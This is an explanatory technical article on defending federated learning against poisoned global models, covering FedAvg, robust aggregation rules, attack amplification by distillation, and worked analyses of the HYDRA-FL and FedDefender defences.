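# Defending federated learning against malicious global models through distillation

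## Federated training, poisoned global models and distillation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines these changes into a new shared model, called the global model, and sends it back for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for mobile phones, which hold photos and typed text that are private and often too bulky to upload. Google's Gboard keyboard has since used federated learning to predict the next word, and the bank WeBank has used it to assess credit risk.

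Federated learning keeps each client's data private, so the server cannot check whether a client computed its model update honestly. One harmful update can damage the global model that every client receives. Most defences try to filter out harmful updates at the server. A smaller line of work changes how honest clients train, so that they can learn from the global model even when it is damaged. Its two central works are *FedDefender*, by Park, Han and colleagues (2023), and *HYDRA-FL*, by Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024). Both use distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs or internal features of another.

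### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. A round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends each of them the current global model, whose parameters are θₜ.
2. Each selected client k starts from θₜ and trains for a few passes over its own dataset Dₖ. The result is its local model, θₖ.
3. The client sends the server its update, Δₖ = θₖ − θₜ.
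4. The server averages the updates, weighting each by the client's share of the data, and adds the average to the global model:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Σₖ (|Dₖ| / |D|) Δₖ

Here |Dₖ| is the number of examples client k holds, and |D| is the total across the clients in the round. Park and colleagues use 20 clients in their experiments. The server picks 10 per round, and each of those makes one pass over its data. In one of their two set-ups, Khan and colleagues use 100 clients, with 10 per round each making five passes.

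Averaging works better when all clients start from the same θₜ. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images and then averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. So a client that distrusts the global model cannot expect its contribution to average well with the others if it starts from its own parameters.

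If client updates are averaged, one malicious client that knows the other updates can set the result to any value it wants. For example, a model has a single parameter and is trained by five clients with equally large datasets. Four honest clients send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0 and add up to 4.0. The fifth wants the average of all five to be −2.0, so it sends 5 × (−2.0) − 4.0 = −14. The model then moves twice as far as it should, in the wrong direction. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same calculation works for any target and any number of parameters, and for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights.

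### Poisoning attacks and the threat model

A poisoned global model is one that malicious updates have affected. Attackers mainly poison a model either to lower its accuracy on all inputs, which is called untargeted poisoning, or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever a trigger is present, but leaves its normal accuracy intact. For example, a driving system might read every road sign correctly except a stop sign with a certain sticker, which it reads as a speed limit sign. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal a backdoor, so researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label.

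Four untargeted attacks recur in the experiments on client-side defence:

- In label flipping, malicious clients train in the ordinary way on data whose labels they have changed at random.
- In LIE (short for "A Little Is Enough"), they shift each parameter away from the honest average by an amount small enough to pass as normal variation.
- In STAT-OPT, they send an update that points against the average honest update.
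- In DYN-OPT, they start from the average honest update and push it in a damaging direction as far as they can without the server's defence catching it.

Unlike label flipping, which needs no knowledge of other participants, the other three attacks need at least some information about what honest clients are sending. Park and colleagues therefore test them as a separate, more advanced scenario. Khan and colleagues go further and give the attacker the honest clients' data and the server's aggregation rule, so that they can measure their defence against a strong opponent.

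The two papers assume the same threat model (who may misbehave and how), except for what the attacker knows. Some clients are malicious and may send the server anything. The server is honest and follows its aggregation rule. The remaining clients are honest, follow the training procedure and hold correctly labelled data. The correct labels are important because they are all an honest client has to check a suspect global model against. The client does not see the other clients' updates and cannot directly tell which clients are malicious.

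Both papers make 20% of the clients malicious by default. Khan and colleagues concede that this is unreasonably high for practical systems, but use it because earlier papers on defences did.

### Robust aggregation and heterogeneous data

Servers usually defend against poisoning with robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule less sensitive to extreme values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two such rules that treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value among the clients' updates. The trimmed mean removes a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.

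Multi-Krum scores whole updates instead. It builds on Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues that scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients in the round and f is the number the server assumes to be malicious. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer honest updates. Practitioners preferred it for years before Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) first proved it robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

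All three rules easily handle the update of −14. They do much worse when honest clients' updates differ from one another, which happens when the clients' data are heterogeneous (or non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed"), meaning that their datasets follow different distributions. For example, one hospital may see mostly elderly patients and another mostly children.

The table shows the result of each rule for the five clients above and for a second group. In the second group, the honest clients hold different kinds of data and send −1.0, 0.2, 1.8 and 3.0, which again average 1.0. The attacker now sends −0.9, which is within the honest range. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, and Multi-Krum assumes one malicious client and keeps four updates.

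| Rule | Similar data, attacker sends −14 | Heterogeneous data, attacker sends −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of honest clients only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain average of all five | −2.00 | 0.62 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In the second group, every robust rule gives a result further from the honest average than plain averaging does. Multi-Krum does worst because it discards the honest update of 3.0 as an outlier but keeps the attacker's −0.9, since an honest update is close to it.

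The numbers are invented, but the weakness is general. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by the worst-case value of a ratio: the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. They show that with f attackers among n clients, no rule can bring this ratio below f / (n − 2f). With five clients and one attacker, the limit is 1/3. Because the resulting error depends on the spread of the honest updates, no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.09 when they are as tightly grouped as the first set, or below about 0.88 when they are as scattered as the second.

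The limit also rises steeply with the number of attackers in a round. For ten clients, it is 1/3 with two attackers and 2 with four. If a server picks 10 clients at random from a pool of 20 that includes four attackers, it picks all four attackers in about 4% of rounds.

The original guarantees for these rules did not cover heterogeneous clients. Yin and colleagues assume that every client draws its data from the same distribution, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are identically distributed.

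Experiments show that heterogeneous data can weaken these defences, though the effect varied by dataset. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on evenly spread and on heterogeneous data. They created the heterogeneous data with the field's standard method, a Dirichlet distribution, which splits each class of a dataset among the clients in random proportions. The parameter δ, here 0.5, sets how uneven the split is, with lower values making the clients more heterogeneous. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with several local training steps per round as in FedAvg, moving from even to heterogeneous data lowered accuracy averaged over the untargeted attacks from 85.9% to 59.7% for the median, from 75.1% to 48.8% for the trimmed mean and from 65.5% to 47.0% for Multi-Krum. Plain averaging reached 56.5% on the heterogeneous data, higher than the trimmed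 mean and Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same change lowered the three rules' accuracy by about two points at most.

How well an aggregation rule works depends as much on the attack as on the data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Park and colleagues, also at δ = 0.5, plain averaging ended at 73.4% accuracy under LIE, while the trimmed mean ended at 39.2% and Multi-Krum at 41.5%. Under DYN-OPT the order reversed, with plain averaging at 62.4% and all three robust rules above 71%. If the attack is not known in advance, the server cannot rely on any of these rules to keep the global model clean, which is the argument for giving honest clients some protection of their own.

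### Client drift and forgotten classes

Heterogeneous data make the global model worse even without an attack. Each client lowers the loss on its own examples, so with every local step its model moves towards a solution that suits those examples and away from one that would suit all clients. This is called client drift. Averaging the drifted models produces a worse model than the clients could have had if their data were alike. Khan and colleagues report that FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack is 70.6% at δ = 0.5, 54.7% at δ = 0.1 and 44.7% at δ = 0.05.

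Much of the loss falls on classes for which a client has few or no examples. Suppose a client has 900 pictures of cats, 100 of dogs and none of ships. The global model it receives can recognise ships because other clients have pictures of them. Local training raises the probability of "cat" or "dog" on every example. Since the probabilities must sum to one, this lowers the probability of "ship", and the client has no ship pictures to raise it again. After a few passes, the local model has largely lost the ability to recognise ships. "Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning" demonstrates this forgetting and introduces FedNTD, a distillation method designed to prevent it.

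An honest client has good reason to preserve what the global model has learned, because its own data cannot replace that knowledge and an update that has lost it also weakens it in the next global model.

### Distillation from the global model

Distillation helps the client retain the global model's knowledge while training its local model. In federated learning, the received global model usually serves as the teacher, which supplies knowledge with its parameters frozen, and the local model is the student, which learns from it. For each training image, the teacher produces a probability for every class. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that these soft outputs carry more information than a label. A label records only that a picture shows a cat, while the teacher's output may also indicate that it looks somewhat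 like a dog and hardly at all like a ship, so the student can learn a little about other classes from the same picture.

A temperature τ controls how much of this detail the student sees. A classifier first computes a raw score zᵢ for each class i and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ(τ) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At a temperature of τ = 1, the ordinary softmax turns scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At τ = 2 the same scores give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the less likely classes carry more weight. At τ = 0.5 they give 0.98, 0.02 and almost nothing, which is close to a plain label. A high temperature shows more about how similar the classes are, but Han and colleagues warn that too high a value makes the student model give too much weight to irrelevant classes.

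The client then trains on a loss with two parts:

L = CE(y, p) + λ · KL(q(τ) ‖ p(τ))

The first part is the cross-entropy between the true label y and the student's output p, which for a single example is −log of the probability the student gives to the correct class. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's softened output q(τ) and the student's, Σᵢ qᵢ(τ) log(qᵢ(τ) / pᵢ(τ)), which is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they become more different. The distillation coefficient λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. When λ = 0, the client trains exactly as in FedAvg, and a larger λ makes the student match the teacher's output more closely.

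With this loss, the client uses the global model both as its starting weights θₜ and as the teacher. Student and teacher are therefore identical at the first training step, so the KL term is zero and has no effect. Once the local data move the student away from θₜ, the term pulls the student's outputs back towards the teacher's. This limits drift and preserves the rare classes if the global model is sound, but if it is poisoned, the pull works against the correction that honest labels would otherwise bring. Distillation can therefore make an attack worse, an effect known as attack amplification.

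A defence that changes the distillation loss directly controls only the teacher's influence on the student. It can lower λ, correct the teacher's outputs before the student learns from them, or confine their influence to part of the network. The client still starts from the poisoned weights, even at λ = 0, and can undo their effect only as far as a few passes over its own data allow. Any further benefit is indirect and comes a round later, after the server averages the cleaner local models with whatever the malicious clients send and the next round's clients start from the result.

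## Why ordinary distillation can strengthen an attack

Khan and colleagues coined the term "attack amplification" and measured the effect in two existing methods, FedNTD and MOON. Park and colleagues had ruled out conventional distillation a year earlier over the same concern, because a corrupted teacher would disrupt local training.

### How the error returns to the server

Amplification builds up over a cycle of four steps.

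1. Malicious updates get through the server's aggregation rule, and the new global model mistakes many cats for dogs.
2. An honest client starts training from this model and also uses it as the teacher.
3. The client's correctly labelled cat pictures move the student away from the mistake, but the distillation term pulls it back, so the student keeps more of the mistake than it would with labels alone.
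4. The client sends its update, which now contains a smaller correction. The server averages it with new malicious updates, and the result is both the starting point and the teacher for the next round.

A model with a single parameter shows how large the effect can become. Suppose the model outputs the number θ for every input, and the correct output is 0. Four honest clients and one malicious client take part in every round, and the server averages their models. Each honest client minimises θ² + λ(θ − θₜ)², where the first part stands for the labels and the second for distillation from the global model θₜ. The minimum is at θₜ · λ/(1 + λ). The malicious client always sends a model with θ = 5, which adds 1 to the average, so the next global model is

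θₜ₊₁ = 0.8 · θₜ · λ/(1 + λ) + 1

Without distillation, the global model stays at 1, because the honest clients remove the whole error in every round, leaving only the attacker's new contribution. It settles at 1.67 with λ = 1 and at 2.5 with λ = 3. As λ grows without limit, it approaches 5, the attacker's own value, although the attacker does the same thing in every case. The example leaves out the benefit of distillation, since these honest clients all agree on the correct output and have no rare classes to forget.

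Distillation does this damage because the clients are the students. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, studied the reverse arrangement, which they call FedDistill. The clients send the server their predictions on a public, unlabelled dataset, and the server trains the global model to match the average prediction. A malicious client can therefore send only probabilities that sum to one, whereas in FedAvg it can send parameters of any size. If a share ρ of the clients is malicious, they can change the gradient of the server's training loss by at most √2 · C · ρ, where C depends on the model and the data.

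In an experiment on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FedAvg collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise, while FedDistill lost only a little accuracy when 45% of them sent random labels. These were simple attacks, and every client's data came from the same distribution. Roux and colleagues also designed attacks on FedDistill that did more damage. Even so, distilling at the server limits what each malicious client can do, whereas distilling at the clients does not, and it also weakens the honest clients' corrections.

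### FedNTD and MOON

*Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) introduces FedNTD (Federated Not-True Distillation), which is designed to prevent forgetting. It uses the ordinary distillation loss, except that it compares the teacher and the student only on the wrong, or "not-true", classes.

L = CE(y, p) + λ · KL(q̃(τ) ‖ p̃(τ))

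Here q̃ and p̃ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after the client removes the true class's score and applies the softmax to the rest. If the scores are 4, 2 and 0 and the first class is the true one, the other two classes get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 1. Lee and colleagues use λ = 1 and τ = 1. Without attackers, on CIFAR-10 at δ = 0.1, ordinary distillation reached 50.8% accuracy and FedNTD reached 54.9%.

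FedNTD's distillation term has no gradient on the true class's score, so a poisoned teacher cannot directly contradict a label. But the teacher has the most influence on the classes the client knows least about. For the client with 900 pictures of cats, 100 of dogs and none of ships, "ship" is a wrong class on all 1,000 pictures, "dog" on 900 and "cat" on 100, so half of the 2,000 comparisons between teacher and student concern ships. In general, a class that makes up a share s of the client's data gets a weight of (1 − s)/(C − 1), where C is now the number of classes.

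This emphasis on missing classes prevents forgetting, but it is also a weakness. The label on a cat picture gives no information about whether the cat looks more like a dog or a ship, so the client cannot use it to correct the teacher on that point. Lee and colleagues warned that if the global model is biased, clients trained with FedNTD are more likely to become similarly biased.

MOON, short for model-contrastive learning, compares internal features instead of outputs. Li, He and Song (2021), in *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, use the representation of an input, which is the vector that the network computes just before its output layer. For each input, the client computes three of these vectors: z from the model it is training, z_glob from the global model, and z_prev from its own local model of the previous round. It then adds λ times the following contrastive loss to the cross-entropy:

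ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(z, z_glob)/τ) / (exp(sim(z, z_glob)/τ) + exp(sim(z, z_prev)/τ)) ]

The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If z is equally similar to the other two vectors, the loss is 0.69. At the default temperature of 0.5, the loss falls to 0.37 if z has a similarity of 0.9 to the global model's vector and 0.5 to the previous local model's. Training therefore moves the client's features towards the global model's and away from those the client learned in the previous round.

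The method assumes that the global model has better features than a model trained on one client's skewed data. This is reasonable without an attack. On CIFAR-10 at δ = 0.5, Li and colleagues found that clients training alone averaged 46.3% accuracy, while FedAvg reached 66.3%. If the global model is poisoned, the assumption can fail. One part of the loss then pulls the client towards damaged features, and the other pushes it away from features it learned from correct labels.

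### The HYDRA-FL case study

Khan and colleagues tested whether FedNTD and MOON improve accuracy when there is no attack but lose more accuracy than FedAvg when there is one. They ran each method in its original code and settings, so the FedNTD results can't be compared with the MOON results. The FedNTD experiments had 100 clients and 200 rounds. The MOON experiments had 10 clients, all of which took part in each of 30 rounds. The server used the trimmed mean in both. They chose the DYN-OPT attack against FedNTD and STAT-OPT against MOON because these had worked well when they tried out the attacks.

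Their most direct evidence comes from varying λ at δ = 0.1. At λ = 0, FedNTD and MOON are both the same as FedAvg. As λ increased, accuracy rose without an attack and fell under attack, both with FedNTD's distillation term and with MOON's contrastive term. HYDRA-FL, the remedy Khan and colleagues propose, therefore reduces distillation at the output and moves part of it to an earlier layer.

They also compared each method with FedAvg on several datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. All scores in the table are accuracies in per cent, and the last column is each method's score under attack minus FedAvg's.

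| Method and data | FedAvg, no attack | Method, no attack | FedAvg, attack | Method, attack | Difference under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedNTD, MNIST | 92.12 | 93.03 | 74.48 | 58.09 | −16.39 |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.05 | 44.69 | 46.94 | 31.27 | 21.72 | −9.55 |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.1 | 54.67 | 56.95 | 35.67 | 32.61 | −3.06 |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.3 | 66.34 | 68.00 | 42.53 | 46.72 | +4.19 |
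| FedNTD, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.5 | 70.57 | 71.79 | 48.27 | 52.51 | +4.24 |
| FedNTD, CIFAR-100 | 26.17 | 29.10 | 12.92 | 13.92 | +1.00 |
| MOON, MNIST | 88.02 | 91.13 | 77.55 | 72.32 | −5.23 |
| MOON, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.1 | 57.76 | 58.80 | 40.90 | 39.90 | −1.00 |
| MOON, CIFAR-10, δ = 0.5 | 63.14 | 63.34 | 60.20 | 57.17 | −3.03 |
| MOON, CIFAR-10, δ = 5 | 71.19 | 70.95 | 68.38 | 67.00 | −1.38 |
| MOON, CIFAR-100 | 28.36 | 29.34 | 24.21 | 23.81 | −0.40 |

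On CIFAR-10, FedNTD does worst compared with FedAvg when the data are most heterogeneous. This fits how FedNTD works, since clients missing more classes depend more on the teacher. MOON doesn't show this trend, as its largest loss on CIFAR-10 is at δ = 0.5, the middle value. Khan and colleagues describe amplification as especially noticeable at high heterogeneity, but their scores support this only for FedNTD.

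Distillation does not always amplify the attack. Khan and colleagues name one exception, FedNTD at δ = 0.5, and their appendix contains another, FedNTD at δ = 0.3 (in a row mislabelled "MOON"). In both cases, FedNTD ended with higher accuracy than FedAvg under attack. It also lost fewer points to the attack than FedAvg did, 19.3 against 22.3 at δ = 0.5 and 21.3 against 23.8 at δ = 0.3.

The results on CIFAR-100 are less clear. The attack reduced FedNTD's accuracy by 15.2 points and FedAvg's by 13.3, but FedNTD had started almost three points higher and still finished one point higher. Khan and colleagues define amplification in their abstract as a larger loss of accuracy, which would include this result, and in their introduction as a fall below FedAvg, which would not. Final accuracy matters more to someone choosing between the two methods, and FedNTD was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100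 with or without the attack.

Some of these differences could be chance, because Khan and colleagues report no variation between runs. In similar runs without an attack, Lee and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 3 points for both FedAvg and FedNTD at δ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, roughly half the gap of 9.55. On MNIST and at the higher values of δ, the standard deviations were below one point. Unless attacks make the results much more variable, the loss of 16.39 points on MNIST and the gains of more than 4 points at δ = 0.3 and 0.5 are very unlikely to be chance. MOON's loss of 0.40 on CIFAR-100 is too small to mean much.

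Whether FedNTD is worth using on very heterogeneous data depends on how likely an attack is. At δ = 0.05, it scored 2.25 points higher than FedAvg without an attack and 9.55 points lower with one, so on average it beats FedAvg only if the chance of an attack is below about 19%. Lee and colleagues measured a gain of 11.9 points without an attack at the same δ. With that gain and the same loss under attack, the limit would rise to about 56%.

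The case study includes no run with ordinary distillation, in which the student matches the teacher on every class. Ordinary distillation would probably be at least as vulnerable as FedNTD, because a poisoned teacher can also directly lower the student's probability for the true class.

### The formal argument

Khan and colleagues also argue mathematically that amplification affects any technique that aligns clients with the server. They write the client's loss as L(λ) = CE + λ · KL and state that, as λ increases, the loss always decreases if no client is malicious and always increases if any client is.

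The formula does not support this. If the model's weights are fixed, the derivative of L with respect to λ is the KL term, which is never negative. For example, if the cross-entropy is 0.4 and the KL term is 0.3, the loss is 0.4 at λ = 0 and 0.7 at λ = 1, whether the teacher is clean or poisoned. MOON's contrastive loss is never negative either, so raising its coefficient with the weights fixed cannot lower the total loss.

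Retraining the model for each value of λ does not help either. A larger λ cannot lower the loss for any given weights, so it cannot lower the smallest loss that training could reach. The cross-entropy at that minimum cannot fall either, because a larger λ puts more emphasis on matching the teacher relative to fitting the labels.

The claim can therefore only be about test loss, the final global model's loss on new data. Distillation can raise or lower test loss with or without an attack. A poisoned teacher may still classify ships better than a client that has no ship pictures, and a clean teacher may classify cats worse than a client that has 900 cat pictures. The number of malicious clients cannot alone determine whether distillation helps or hurts, because then even an attacker who barely changed the global model would turn the whole benefit of distillation into harm. The claim that distillation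 amplifies attacks rests on the experiments, but in those FedNTD sometimes did better than FedAvg under attack.

Khan and colleagues also cite a result by Lee and colleagues on gradient diversity, which measures how much the clients' gradients disagree. This measure is the average squared length of the clients' gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Lee and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that preserving knowledge of the missing classes lowers this ratio. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that clients become more similar to a poisoned global model. However, the proof assumes that the preserved knowledge is correct, and closer agreement is harmful only if the clients agree on something wrong.

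Closer agreement among honest updates could even help the server. According to *FedGuard* (2025), honest clients that receive a poisoned global model send back abnormally distant updates, which makes attacks on Krum more likely to succeed. Distillation keeps honest updates closer together, which reduces the error of robust rules such as the trimmed mean. This may be why FedNTD did better than FedAvg under attack at δ = 0.3 and 0.5, though Khan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

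## Building a training target from true labels and teacher outputs

In FedDefender, a defence by Park and colleagues, an honest client uses the global model as a teacher and compares its prediction with the true label on every training example. If the prediction matches the label, most of the training target comes from the teacher, and if the teacher confidently predicts a different label, almost all of the target comes from the true label. The client uses this mixture, called the refined label, to train an auxiliary classifier attached partway through the local model, and still trains the model's main output on the true label.

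### The steps and the teacher weight

Take an image with K possible classes, of which c is the correct one. The label y is a list of K numbers, with a 1 for class c and 0 for every other class (a one-hot label). The client then does the following:

1. It runs the frozen global model on the image and gets a prediction q, which is K probabilities that sum to one.
2. It computes the teacher weight α, which is the cosine similarity between y and q.
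3. It softens the prediction with a temperature of τ = 2, which gives q(τ).
4. It forms the refined label, ŷ = (1 − α) · y + α · q(τ).
5. It trains the student to minimise the cross-entropy −Σᵢ ŷᵢ log pᵢ, where p is the student's output at the ordinary temperature of 1.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Since y has a length of 1 and is zero everywhere except at the correct class, the formula reduces to

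α = q_c / ‖q‖ = q_c / √(q₁² + q₂² + … + q_K²)

The teacher weight α is therefore the probability of the true class divided by the length of the prediction vector. For a given true-class probability, a teacher that puts its error on one wrong class gets less weight than one that spreads it over several. Suppose two teachers both give the true class a probability of 0.3 in a ten-class problem. If the first puts the other 0.7 on a single wrong class, its α is 0.39. If the second spreads it evenly over all nine wrong classes, its α is 0.79.

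Each example gets its own α, so a global model that mistakes cats for dogs but recognises ships loses influence only on the cat pictures. By contrast, Khan and colleagues use fixed distillation coefficients in HYDRA-FL and never compare the teacher's output with the label.

### An older idea turned round

Earlier methods also mixed labels with predictions, but their purpose was to handle wrong labels. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) trains a network on a weighted sum of the given label and the network's own current prediction, with the same weight for every example. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) varies the weight by example. It trains two networks and uses each network's loss on an example to estimate the probability w that the given label y is correct. The other network then trains on w · y + (1 − w) · p, where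 p is its own prediction.

DivideMix treats a large disagreement between model and label as evidence against the label, while FedDefender treats it as evidence against the model. Both rules are sensible under their own assumptions, but FedDefender's depends on the client's labels being correct. Suppose someone has mislabelled a cat picture as a dog, and a sound teacher gives it 0.8 for "cat" and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The teacher weight falls to 0.03, and the refined label puts 0.97 on "dog". The client therefore almost entirely ignores the teacher's prediction on mislabelled examples, where it would have helped most.

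### Softening under the name "Sharpen"

Park and colleagues call the function in step 3 "Sharpen", although at their setting it does the opposite. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, a method for learning from few labels, define a function of that name:

Sharpen(q, τ)ᵢ = qᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/τ)

They use a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling, making the largest one more dominant. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which brings the probabilities closer together. This is equivalent to dividing the teacher's raw scores by 2 before the softmax.

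Conventions for applying the temperature differ, so anyone writing the code has to get the direction right. Reed and colleagues multiply the scores by the temperature, so a higher value sharpens the distribution. If a ten-class teacher gives 0.8 to the true class and spreads the rest evenly, multiplying by 2 gives a refined label with 0.99 on the true class, while dividing by 2 gives 0.40. Park and colleagues cite *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which divides by the temperature, so a temperature of 2 should soften the distribution. The documentation for Park and colleagues' released code lists the temperature as an option but does not explain how the code applies it. It lists no option for the teacher weight α, which is consistent with a rule that computes α from the data.

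The order of steps 2 and 3 also matters. Computing α from the softened prediction would reduce the formula to the square root of q_c at τ = 2. A teacher that gives the true class a probability of 0.05 and a wrong class 0.90 would then get a weight of 0.22 instead of about 0.06.

### Two pulls on the student

For any target that sums to one, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's raw score zᵢ is pᵢ − ŷᵢ. Substituting the refined label gives

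∂H/∂zᵢ = (1 − α)(pᵢ − yᵢ) + α(pᵢ − qᵢ(τ))

The first term pulls the student's output towards the label, and the second pulls it towards the teacher's softened output. The split into these two terms is exact because α depends only on the label and the frozen teacher, so it stays constant for each example as the student trains.

The refined label is a weighted sum of the true label and the teacher's output, so training on it is the same as training on two cross-entropy losses, one against the true label with a weight of 1 − α and one against the teacher's output with a weight of α. Hinton and colleagues found that adding two losses worked better than using the true labels to modify the teacher's outputs. The two approaches are identical at a single temperature when the modification is a weighted sum, but separate losses can each have their own temperature. Hinton and colleagues apply the same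 high temperature to teacher and student in the distillation loss and use a temperature of 1 in the label loss. FedDefender softens only the teacher in this step.

### Four teachers compared

The table contains worked examples for four predictions in a ten-class problem. If a description gives probabilities for only some classes, the remaining probability is split evenly among the others.

| Teacher's prediction | α | True class after softening | True class in refined label | Largest wrong class in refined label | Each remaining class |
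|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: 0.80 on the true class | 0.997 | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Uniform: 0.10 on every class | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.715 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Split: 0.45 on the true class, 0.45 on a wrong one | 0.706 | 0.300 | 0.506 | 0.212 | 0.035 |
| Confidently wrong: 0.05 on the true class, 0.90 on a wrong one | 0.055 | 0.124 | 0.951 | 0.029 | 0.002 |

For the split teacher, each of the eight remaining classes has a probability of 0.0125. The length of the prediction is √(2 × 0.45² + 8 × 0.0125²) = 0.637, so α = 0.45 / 0.637 = 0.706. The square roots of the probabilities are 0.671 for each of the two leading classes and 0.112 for each of the others, and the ten roots sum to 2.236. Dividing by this sum gives softened probabilities of 0.30 for each leading class and 0.05 for each of the others. In the training target, the true class has a probability of 0.294 + 0.706 × 0.30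 = 0.506, and the leading wrong class has 0.706 × 0.30 = 0.212.

The rule works as intended for the confidently wrong teacher. The refined label is almost the same as the plain label and assigns only 0.029 to the class the teacher chose.

Oddly, the good teacher gives the softest target of the four, with only 0.40 on the true class, because α is so close to 1 that the label nearly disappears, and the softening then halves the teacher's confidence. If the student currently gives the true class 0.5, then by the gradient formula the good teacher's target lowers the true-class score, while the confidently wrong teacher's target raises it. Training on the good teacher's target should do little harm to accuracy, since the true class still gets six times as much as any other, but it makes the auxiliary classifier less confident than the teacher it learns from. If Park and colleagues had also softened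 the student's output, as Hinton and colleagues do, a student that matched the good teacher would need almost no correction.

The effect grows with the number of classes. With 100 classes, the same teacher produces a refined label with only 0.17 on the true class. This assumes the teacher spreads its remaining 0.2 evenly over the wrong classes, which is the extreme case. If it put all 0.2 on one wrong class, the true class would get 0.68, whatever the number of classes.

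### How much error can get through

The true class always has the largest share of the refined label, however bad the teacher is. If the teacher gives a wrong class at least as much probability as the true class, the true class's share of the refined label is still larger than the wrong class's by at least 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. The gap is smallest when the teacher gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5.

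At τ = 2, a teacher can still move up to about 0.37 of the target to a single wrong class, which happens when it gives the true class 0.62 and the wrong class 0.38. That teacher's top answer is correct, yet it passes on more error than the split teacher in the table and about thirteen times as much as the confidently wrong one. The cosine rule works well against blatant mistakes but much less well against a teacher that ranks the true class first while giving a wrong class substantial probability.

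Park and colleagues have some evidence that checking the teacher helps. On CIFAR-10, with Multi-Krum at the server, they replaced their distillation step with conventional distillation, which does not correct the teacher. Accuracy fell below that of a version without distillation. Because they replaced the whole step at once, the result does not show how much of the difference comes from the refined label and how much from the rest of the design.

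### A uniform teacher still counts

A teacher that gives every class the same probability provides no information about the image, but the client still uses its prediction. With K classes, each probability is 1/K and the length of the prediction is 1/√K, so α = 1/√K. The value of α is therefore about 0.32 for ten classes, 0.10 for 100 and 0.07 for 200. A rule with a cut-off can drop a teacher altogether. For example, in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025), a client stops learning from the global model when a KL divergence exceeds a threshold.

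A uniform teacher is fairly harmless. Its refined label is (1 − α) · y + α/K, which is the formula for label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little of the target from the true class to all classes equally. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) mostly discuss smoothing factors of 0.05 and 0.1, so 0.32 is high for ten classes. But they also tried larger factors on CIFAR-10, training centrally and without attackers. A ResNet-56 kept gaining accuracy up to a factor of 0.6, while the accuracy of a smaller network, an AlexNet, fell slightly.

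Smoothing may do harm in later rounds, because this round's students help to form the next round's teacher. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing removes information about which classes resemble one another, which makes a network a worse teacher. On MNIST, a teacher trained with smoothing had a lower test error than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error (0.91% against 0.74%). It is unknown whether this happens over many rounds of FedDefender.

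### Errors the label cannot reveal

The teacher weight α does not depend on which wrong class gets which probability. Suppose a teacher gives a cat picture 0.80 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.05 for "ship". If an attack swaps the last two numbers, α stays at 0.98, but the refined label puts 0.25 on "ship" and 0.15 on "dog" instead of the other way round. The client cannot detect the swap.

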